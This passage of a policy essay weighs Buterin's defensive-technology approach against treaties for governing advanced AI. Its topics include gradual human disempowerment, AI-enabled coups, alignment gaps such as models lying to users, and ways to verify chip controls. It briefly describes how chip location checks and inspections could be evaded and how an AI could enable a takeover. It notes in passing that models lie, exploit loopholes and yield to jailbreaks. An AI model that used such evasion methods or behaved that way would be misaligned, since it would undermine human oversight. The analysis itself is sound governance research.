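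Scher and colleagues go further and call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They suggest advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation, but offer little evidence for such confidence about inventions that do not exist. Their case against relying on defence alone would hold even if the chance were modest, because a government would want another plan as well if one such weapon would cause extinction. They propose an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence. Buterin also wanted a treaty, on advanced hardware, so the dispute is mainly over whether defence or an agreement should be the foundation.

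### When nobody attacks

People could also lose control of the future without any AI seizing power or disobeying its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This need has protected people even where they had little say. People's influence as buyers also depends on it, since someone who buys a cup of coffee usually has the money because an employer needs her work.

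If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed. Competition will then favour companies and states that take humans out of decisions, much as Buterin warned in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of competition between states which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

A government's budget shows how the protection could weaken. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on what people earn and spend. Suppose also that spending 5 on schools would raise both by a tenth. The schools would then bring in 8 in extra tax, so even a ruler who doesn't care about children will fund them. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and people only 20, the same schools bring in 2, which is less than they cost. Voters may still demand schools, but the government no longer has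 a financial reason to provide them.

The closest real cases are states that live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less answerable when they need less from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil wealth has made authoritarian governments less likely to become democracies since the 1970s, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was an established democracy before it found its large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive for decades after a government comes to need less from its citizens. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and a heavily automated state might not.

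It is hard to say what a defensive tool would defend against when humans lose power gradually. A company replaces its accountants because software is cheaper, and a ministry lets an AI draft its regulations because the drafts come faster. Nobody has attacked either of them, and each choice may be sensible by itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity could lose control through a build-up of such decisions, many of them rational. Securing the company's computers would protect its accounting software but would not stop the company from replacing its accountants.

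A defensive tool can add to the gradual loss of human power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of an AI that monitors hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak. Buterin's pandemic story, set in 2042, depends on this kind of monitoring. If health agencies come to rely on a single system and stop employing a range of experts, they lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Using many independent systems, as Buterin prefers, would reduce this danger, but it would not keep the experts employed.

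Buterin proposes decentralisation to prevent "irreversible human disempowerment", but it helps less than it might seem to. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that as AI replaces workers, income moves from them to the owners of capital, a much smaller group, whichever companies win. Open models could stop a few laboratories from taking all the profit, yet the money might still go to chip makers or to businesses that use the models. More competition could also push companies harder to remove people from decisions. Giving citizens part-ownership of AI would address the problem more directly, but that requires taxes or property law.

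Some tools would help people use the influence they still have. Kulveit and colleagues want ways to measure how many decisions AI makes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. These delegates resemble Buterin's loyal personal AI. Their design matters because *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, distinguishes deferring to an AI, which may be harmless, from coming away with a distorted view of reality or values that are not one's own. But even a delegate that bargains well for a worker cannot make an employer need her work.

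The political remedies have serious weaknesses too. Kulveit and colleagues discuss laws that require human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind. Redistribution can give the state more power over people who come to depend on its payments. The paper says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the gradual loss of human power, and it calls for research into how an entire society of people and AI systems could continue to serve human interests.

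In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens people's loss of influence but leave out feedback that slows it, such as resistance. People often act on what they expect to happen. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and workers and voters may likewise mobilise against AI long before it has replaced them. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and replied that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence the governments and media through which people might resist. Whether resistance succeeds therefore depends on how early it starts and how well people organise.

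### Gaining control within the law

A government or company could also deliberately gain overwhelming power without breaking the law. A company might attract most of the world's customers because its AI is the best, spend the profits on larger data centres, and buy its competitors with regulators' approval. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that AI has become more capable by using ever more computing power, data and electricity, so concentration of power may be the "default path". A president might win an election, appoint loyal officials, and persuade parliament to let AI do much of the work of the police and army.

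In the past, a leader needed many people to cooperate, and some refused. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit did not carry out the plan to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems loyal to a leader alone could remove the need for such cooperation. Even without autonomous weapons, such systems in government offices could help a leader spy on opponents, censor them and spread propaganda.

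Defensive technology protects whoever owns it, and in these cases the owner may be the danger. Secure software would keep foreign hackers out of a president's surveillance system, but it wouldn't protect citizens from the president. Encryption is an important exception because it can protect citizens from their own government, though the law can limit who is able to use it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after the government reportedly ordered the company to provide access to protected data. The encryption had not been broken, and people elsewhere could still use the service.

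Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that power could concentrate gradually as well as through deliberate seizures. She was enthusiastic about AI tools that help people understand events and about giving several branches of government access to the best systems. A court or parliament with its own capable AI could examine what a president's AI was doing. Engineers can build that AI, but legislators have to pay for it, and judges need the power to act on what it finds.

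Having many AI developers might make a takeover less likely, but Barnett and Scher are unsure how much it would spread power, since someone trying to seize control could still use methods such as extortion. Buterin's proposal to force companies to share technology would address the concentration of power more directly than a defensive device could. But it would need a government strong enough to impose it and restrained enough not to keep the technology for itself.

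### The part that engineers have to solve

Politics alone cannot make a superintelligence safe. A treaty can forbid people to build an unsafe AI, but its signatories would still not know how to make a safe one. Building a safe one requires alignment, the work of making a system pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues explain that engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give the system a particular goal. In 2025 developers still could not reliably stop their models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks or yielding to users who tried to talk them past their safeguards.

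Scher and colleagues accept this, although their plan is more political. They propose a halt to give researchers time, perhaps decades, and suggest lifting it only when the field has a years-long record of solving alignment problems and its experts agree that the methods work. A permanent halt would avoid the need for a solution, but every country would have to maintain it forever.

Alignment has some of the features of a successful technical fix. If researchers found a method that worked, every copy of the resulting AI would have the protection built in, much as a vaccine works even in a badly run clinic. But researchers do not yet have a standard technique that works on systems smarter than people, or an agreed way to measure success. A method would also protect the world only if even the least careful developer used it, and Kokotajlo expects safety work to delay a company by months in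 the AI race. Governments might have to make the method compulsory.

Buterin's defences also depend on solving alignment, because a personal AI cannot protect its owner from manipulation if nobody can make it loyal. He supports alignment work, except where it turns into work on making AI more capable. Even an obedient superintelligence could be dangerous, depending on whom it obeyed. Scher and colleagues estimate that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control it.

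The missing science also limits the agreements governments can make. Barnett and Scher say that nobody could currently write a workable treaty banning only misaligned AI, because no test reliably distinguishes a misaligned system from a safe one. Governments that fear misaligned AI therefore have to restrict much more research, including work that may be harmless, which gives companies and countries more reason to refuse. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, suggested in the LessWrong thread that learning to evaluate alignment by 2028 might matter more than learning to build an aligned AI by then. A trustworthy test would let a company discover that its own system was dangerous and let rival states agree to ban dangerous systems without giving up the rest.

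## Can technology make agreements on AI easier to reach and keep?

A reliable test for misaligned AI would help governments verify compliance with a treaty. Nuclear arms control relied on similar tools, and its history shows how much they can help.

### Satellites and tremors

In 1955 President Eisenhower suggested that American and Soviet aircraft should photograph each other's countries. Soviet leaders refused because they saw the plan as licensed spying. Five years later American satellites began taking the pictures anyway, and Soviet satellites soon did the same. So when the two governments froze their missile launchers in the 1972 SALT I agreements (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), each could count the other's silos and submarines from orbit without sending an inspector. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

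The satellites also influenced what the two governments limited. They could photograph a silo but not show how many warheads the missile inside carried. This is one reason SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, although American planners also wanted to keep their lead in missiles with multiple warheads.

In 1963 the same governments had failed to ban underground nuclear tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. Tests in the air spread radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far away. Other countries detect an underground test mainly by its tremor, and seismologists at the time could not reliably tell a small test from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites and had reduced its demand to seven visits a year. Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected the inspectors would be spies, offered two or three. The treaty they signed that August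 left underground testing legal, and both countries continued it until the early 1990s.

Better seismology would have made the argument over inspection visits less important, but it would not have guaranteed a treaty. A ban on all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, and its sensor network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first, which had a yield of about a kiloton or less. But the American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty has never come into force. The United States also left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

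Checking compliance therefore lets rivals sign more kinds of agreements without trusting each other, but it does not make them want to sign. In the two-developer game, better detection lowers the penalty needed to deter a developer from racing, but the developers still have to agree on a penalty.

### Buterin's soft pause

A soft pause would let the parties to an agreement stop AI computing as well as monitor it. Buterin proposed that makers of industrial AI hardware fit it with a trusted chip, one its owner cannot easily alter. The machine would keep running only if the chip received three digital signatures each week, which are codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each signature would come from a different major international body, at least one of which would have no military ties.

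Each signature would work on every machine, whether in California or Shenzhen, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all of them. Buterin adds that the chip could require proof that the bodies had published their signatures on a blockchain, which would make it harder to pass them privately to a favoured customer.

Phones and laptops would not carry the chip, so some computing would continue. Buterin aims to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work, and that a runaway AI with 10 to 100 times less computing power might lose a fast contest with humans that it would otherwise win.

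He also argues that the mechanism would place little burden on developers until someone used it. Connecting to the internet every week for a signature would be a nuisance, but he counts this as an advantage because it would make consumers resist any attempt to extend the scheme to their own devices.

The mechanism would take time to become useful, because machines already in service would lack the chip. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year and every new machine carries the chip from today. After two years the old machines would still supply a ninth of the total, so a pause would cut computing power by about 89 per cent. After four years it would cut almost 99 per cent. Governments would therefore have to require the chip years before they expected to need it.

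Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to start a pause, deliberately or by accident. Suppose each body has a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly failing to sign, because of a hack or a political quarrel. The chance of an accidental shutdown is then about 6 per cent a year. If two signatures were enough to keep the machines running, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent. But if each body had an even chance of recognising a real emergency, Buterin's rule would stop the machines 87.5 per cent of the time, and the looser rule only half the time.

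Buterin expects ordinary safety laws to exempt the armed forces, and he designed the pause to make that difficult. If an army's machines needed the same signatures as everyone else's, they would stop too. But a government could still exempt its military by ordering hardware without the chip. Buterin suggests random hardware inspections, and armies would have to let the inspectors in. He admits that the plan has holes, and he calls it a stopgap because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years.

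### Finding the chips

A pause or a limit on training works only if governments know where the hardware is. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in November 2025 under which countries, led by the United States and China, would locate it together. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and not restrict smaller ones. The ban is strict enough to rule out a run as large as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous.

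Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would follow new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take a week or two to reach the lower threshold and two to four years to reach the upper one, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A small research group could therefore keep working but could not train a forbidden model quickly.

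Governments could also estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. A server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method cannot show which side of a nearby border the chip is on, and it fails if someone extracts the key and replies from a machine close to the server.

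Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100 chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that software would still deter large smugglers, who would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

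*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It found that signals backed by physical inspections would be the most robust method, at a cost governments could bear, but warned that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

The US Congress is considering location checks for a different purpose, to stop chips being smuggled to China. The Chip Security Act would require the checks for exported AI chips, and lawmakers may attach it to the annual defence bill. In March 2026 the industry's trade association called such requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They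 put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported putting a group of bills on chip sales to China into the defence bill.

The Chip Security Act would be a weak basis for an arms control regime. The version that a House committee passed in March lists on-site audits as only one of several acceptable checks and calls them "periodic". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence first. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors follow the same principle. The act also says that it must not be read as requiring a kill switch, and the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites this to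 reassure Nvidia. Buterin's weekly signature is a kill switch, so some campaigners for location checks are promising not to support it as the next step.

How governments introduce these tools also affects whether rivals will accept them later. Buterin complains that export controls assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". Beijing sees them similarly. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, and a year later Beijing denounced the proposed American controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Chinese government that has spent years looking for American spyware in its chips may not want a signature device designed by an American company. A joint scheme would probably need designs that both countries could inspect.

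### A verified deal between the United States and China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, described the most detailed deal of this kind in a new scenario, *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, and details one version of the Plan A that Alexander later contrasted with Plan C. In the scenario, an American president in the late 2020s sees that AI is about to speed up its own development and concludes that neither the United States nor China can slow down alone. The president proposes a joint regime, and China accepts, partly because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie.

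*Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, explains how the two governments would carry out the plan without trusting each other. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Then they would locate existing chips; the project expects them to find about 98.5 per cent. Finally, they would move the chips into licensed data centres where each country's auditors could watch the other's work.

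With the chips under watch, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly a decade using those systems to work on alignment and other problems. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040. Meanwhile, the remaining 1.5 per cent of the chips could be used to train a secret military AI. The project calculates that, with about 65 monitored chips for each hidden one, a secret effort would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

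The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success, and infers that cheating would not be worth trying. A reader replied that China could gain by cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed America down. But China would get the same slowdown by keeping its promise, without the risk of inspectors catching it, so the slowdown is a better reason to expect China to sign than to cheat.

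Kokotajlo's team assumes that the deal may collapse. Computing power would have grown enormously by then, so a new race would be faster than the first. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that the team would therefore make the growth reversible. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the Americans would build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

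### What engineers have built so far

Plan A requires knowing whether chips are serving users or training new models, which their location does not show. One proposed tool is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic between racks of chips. Inspectors would regenerate a small random sample of the recorded answers on the approved model. If the results matched, the chips had been doing what their owner declared.

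The sample could be tiny. If inspectors reran one computation in 10,000, a cheat who slipped in 50,000 forbidden computations would have less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection. It is harder to decide who should own the machine that does the checking. The inspectors' own machine might leak the company's secrets, but if the company owns it, the inspectors cannot be sure what program it is running.

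Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid this dilemma, because a company could prove that it ran an approved model without revealing the model. In one small experiment, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as producing the answer. The delay may matter less than it seems, because only a few randomly chosen answers would need a proof.

| Tool | What it would do | State in December 2026 |
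|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellite images, power use | Find large data centres | Available now |
| Inspectors on site | Count chips and look for tampering | Common in nuclear and export control, but no AI agreement uses them |
| Timed signals | Give a chip's rough location | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Network taps and reruns | Show whether chips are training a model | Designs and partial tests |
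| Regular memory wipes | Stop training from building up between checks | Early tests, far too slow |
| Tamper-proof monitoring inside the chip | Show what a chip is doing without a visit | Research |
| Weekly signatures | Stop industrial AI hardware everywhere | Buterin's proposal |

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists some of the remaining work on taps. Splitting the light in an optical cable weakens it, and engineers do not yet know whether the signal will need amplifying. Manufacturers would also have to make the devices in large numbers. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration at an existing data centre that only serves users. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on monitoring technology, expects it to be ready within one to two years. Until then, Scher and colleagues would have inspectors stay with the chips. This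 needs no new technology, but governments would have to admit foreign officials to some of their most secret buildings.

### Who holds the keys?

A switch that can stop the world's AI would be a target for theft, and a government that holds one could use it as a weapon. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that under Plan A either power could eventually halt the chips at any time, with cruder switches until the cryptography is ready. In the same scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37 because AI does the rest of the work, so stopping a rival's chips would be like cutting off its electricity. Each government could do this to the other, which may deter both, but the country that depended less on AI would have more to gain from doing it.

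Buterin's design is less aggressive because nobody could use it against a single country. If one body withheld its signature, everyone's machines would stop, including those of the government that had pressured it. But he doesn't name the three bodies or say what evidence should lead one of them to refuse. International organisations depend on their members for money and staff, and the governments with the most AI are also among the largest contributors.

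Some critics of Plan A called it a global panopticon. Alexander compares its rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections while the rest of the population is unaffected. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on phones and computers would require linking together about 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world, and Alexander thinks no government could do that secretly. Governments would therefore have no reason to inspect people's laptops.

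This is a good reply as long as consumer hardware remains weak and scarce. Plan A accepts that if output were heading towards about twice the present level, governments might have to limit it or require redesigned chips that cannot train AI. It would also ban new models with openly released weights after 2030. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that others with enough chips could build similar models. Alexander admits that a government could adopt the ban without the sharing. That would concern Buterin more than the paperwork, because d/acc is supposed to spread power and the regime would leave the most capable models with a few licensed companies.

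### When computing power stops being a good measure

Every scheme here relies on powerful AI needing many expensive chips. Better algorithms reduce the number needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress was cutting the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold each year. At that rate, a training job that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 41 in five years and 14 in six, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

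This is slower than the five years Buterin gives for reaching a laptop, though AI now does some of the research and may speed up progress. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let governments change the thresholds. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. Such research is much harder to detect than a data centre, just as underground nuclear tests were harder to detect in 1963 than missile silos were in 1972.

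Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices and competitors can catch up, but this would also help a secret project. In the discussion under the release post, one commenter wanted to restrict the spread of new methods, arguing that someone will probably publish one efficient enough for modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, estimating that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. If that is right, limits on chips also slow the discovery of methods that get around them, and a treaty might last long enough to be useful.

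### Can a tool that needs a treaty be solutionist?

Technology can make a deal easy to check without making it politically possible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres that the president quickly reorganises in Plan A. Congress controls the money, and the courts would hear the owners' claims.

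Plan A acknowledges much of this, and puts the chance of its proposal or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. He also expects such a deal to need far more than a signature. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials who distrusted each other were in constant contact over how to fight a common enemy.

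Verification is not a techno-fix as Sætra and Selinger define the term, because it does not avoid the use of political power. Weinberg wanted technology to reduce the number of decisions a society has to make, but Buterin's chip would add one, since three institutions would have to decide every week whether the world's AI should keep running. Morozov's complaint about makers who define a problem by what their tool can do doesn't apply either. The soft pause starts from the problem that nobody will stop while their rivals continue, and its chip is useless until governments have dealt with that problem.

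People can still make solutionist claims for such tools. Alexander calls Plan A's deal "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side were trying hard to cheat. Monitoring can reveal cheating, but a government can also leave openly, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. Plan A includes plans for a collapse, but a politician who bought the monitoring equipment and thought the diplomacy was finished would be making a solutionist mistake.

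Engineers can reasonably start before the diplomats because the equipment will take a long time to build. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev were both interested in a wider nuclear test ban but had no agreed way to check compliance. A president who wanted Plan A in 2028 could face the same problem if nobody had tested the taps and location checks by then.

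## Where does the critique claim too much?

When engineers build inspection tools before diplomats are ready, they assume their work will not make a treaty less likely. Critics of d/acc fear that it will, because a government with a promising tool may see less need to pass a law or sign an agreement. Meta's decision to replace professional fact-checkers with volunteers' notes is one example. Climate researchers began studying how often this happens long before AI researchers did.

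### Does one remedy weaken support for another?

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight or by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Opponents worry that voters who hear that a technology can cool the planet may stop supporting emissions cuts. They call this moral hazard, the insurers' term for people taking less care once somebody else will bear the loss.

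Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested whether reading about solar geoengineering makes people less willing to support climate action. The 2,284 American participants read about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. All of them also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. They then decided whether to give away up to 30 pence that they had earned. In the geoengineering group, 15.4 per cent gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3 per cent in the emissions group and 14.8 per cent in the racism group. Average support for a carbon tax was 3.71 out of 5 in the geoengineering group and about 3.8 in the others. Chance could explain these differences, and the data ruled out a change of more than five percentage points in the likelihood of donating.

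Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, gave 2,509 Americans a balanced account of solar geoengineering, a message about cutting emissions, both or neither. The geoengineering account did not reduce average support for a set of eight climate policies, and it made people slightly less confident that technology could solve the problem without deep cuts in emissions. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner tested about 340,000 Facebook users and found that mentioning geoengineering mostly neither drew people to an environmental charity nor put them off, except when the messenger or the message was extreme. Overselling the technology can reduce support for cutting emissions, however. In 2019 Raimi and colleagues lowered Americans' support with a text suggesting that,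 with solar geoengineering, "we wouldn't have to do much more".

A gentler remedy weakened support more. In 2019 American researchers published six experiments on a carbon tax and a "nudge" that signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. When people could choose only whether to adopt the tax, 70 per cent did. When the nudge was also available, 55 per cent chose the tax, although they could have both. The researchers then questioned graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had influenced policy in their work. Among those asked about the tax first, 76 per cent supported it, compared with 59 per cent of those who considered the nudge first. In a later experiment, support for the tax recovered when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve.

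The two sets of results probably differ because people feel differently about the remedies. Spraying acid into the sky sounds alarming and reminds people that the climate is in trouble. The nudge was painless, and participants in the first experiment thought it would work about as well as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Most d/acc tools are closer to the nudge. Clean air and secure software don't frighten people, so the reassuring results on geoengineering may not apply to them. But the nudge experiments also suggest a simple safeguard, which is to tell people how much of the problem a tool leaves unsolved.

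It can be reasonable for people to support other measures less once they have a defensive tool. A city with clean indoor air has less reason to close its schools during an epidemic. This displacement does harm when people give up more protection than the tool provides.

### The critics' reply

Surveys may miss what causes the delay. Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) reviewed the dispute in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* and found that the conclusions depend on the method. Researchers who study individuals tend to leave out the economic and political setting in which companies and governments put off cutting emissions. If a power company causes the delay, for example, a survey of voters would reveal little about it.

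Green Alliance (2020), a British environmental think tank, gives the example of officials who for years approved new coal power plants on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready". In practice this meant leaving some space for the equipment, and a car park was enough. The promise of a future technology made a polluting plant acceptable, and an opinion survey would not have detected this effect. *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism* describes a similar pattern in American finance, where some policymakers have wanted lenient rules for products, particularly cryptocurrencies, that do not solve the problems they are promoted as solving.

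The size of the effect is much less certain. *Beyond 'doing both'* (2026) says that reliance on future carbon removal could be pushing the world 0.3 to 1.5 °C past the Paris Agreement's limit of 1.5 °C. This range comes partly from McLaren (2020), who estimated how far promised removal might replace emissions cuts. Such estimates show how much warming could result if governments made this substitution on a large scale, but they do not measure how much governments have done so.

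Excessive fear of displacement is also harmful. In the experiment reported in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. Players did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but those acting as policymakers expected them to, which discouraged the policymakers from using it. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that opposing research adds to the dangers of both climate change and geoengineering. Fear of displacement could do similar harm in d/acc if a funder rejected good vaccine research because it might weaken support for a treaty.

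### The evidence on AI

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on AI by telling some people about defensive technology and then measuring their support for a law or treaty. In the closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), 2,142 Americans saw messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. This fits the critics' worry, although those messages described a benefit of AI rather than protection from it.

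Promises of safety also make people more willing to go ahead. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers imagined that their company's largest model had feelings. Their average support for the project was −0.60 (opposition) if they heard there were no safeguards against its suffering, and +0.54 if they heard there were. The greater support is reasonable if the safeguards work.

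A weaker law can displace a stronger one in the same way. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, asked American voters about a data centre in their area. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57 per cent wanted a ban, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. A campaigner for a ban could therefore object to the safeguards for the same reason that critics of solutionism object to tools.

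Other studies have examined whether fear of one AI danger distracts people from others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, in which stories about AI wiping out humanity raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that California passed laws on deepfakes during the debate about extinction. Public concern about AI is evidently not a fixed quantity, though legislators' time and funders' budgets are more limited.

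### The record of political remedies

A critic who wants politics instead of tools should also show that politics can work. In the United States, attempts to control the most powerful models have mostly failed. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on safety testing for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that its focus on the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

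In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That left states free to pass their own AI laws, but it created no federal rule.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Critics warned Buterin in January 2025 that human-level AI might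 be three years away. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would begin in July 2028, six months after that date.

On 30 November Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact, which is still only a proposal, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes an AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

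Critics can reply that the public supports them and that governments can force companies to change when they try. In a survey of 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found that majorities in both parties supported five AI proposals before Congress. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, reports that the big platforms have made many more child-safety changes since a British code on children's privacy came into force in 2021. This is good evidence that law can work on an industry governments understand, but regulators had had years to learn how social media worked, and no government feared that protecting children would give a rival a military advantage.

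### What Buterin's polls can show

Buterin's 2023 polls suggest that some people who might be expected to resist political restraint would accept it. In all nine polls, more respondents chose a ten-year delay of advanced AI than a ten-year monopoly on it, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body.

The poll samples were small and self-selected, and many respondents presumably distrusted central authority already. The same people may have voted in several polls, so the nine results are much weaker evidence than nine independent surveys. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults and found very strong support for oversight of the most powerful systems, so the wish for restraint extends beyond Buterin's followers.

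Buterin's polls also offered only two choices, both drastic. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and an outright ban, they chose standards by 66 per cent to 21. Buterin's polls are therefore fair evidence that his readers dislike monopolies, but weak evidence that the wider public would choose a ban over enforceable rules.

### Comparing like with like

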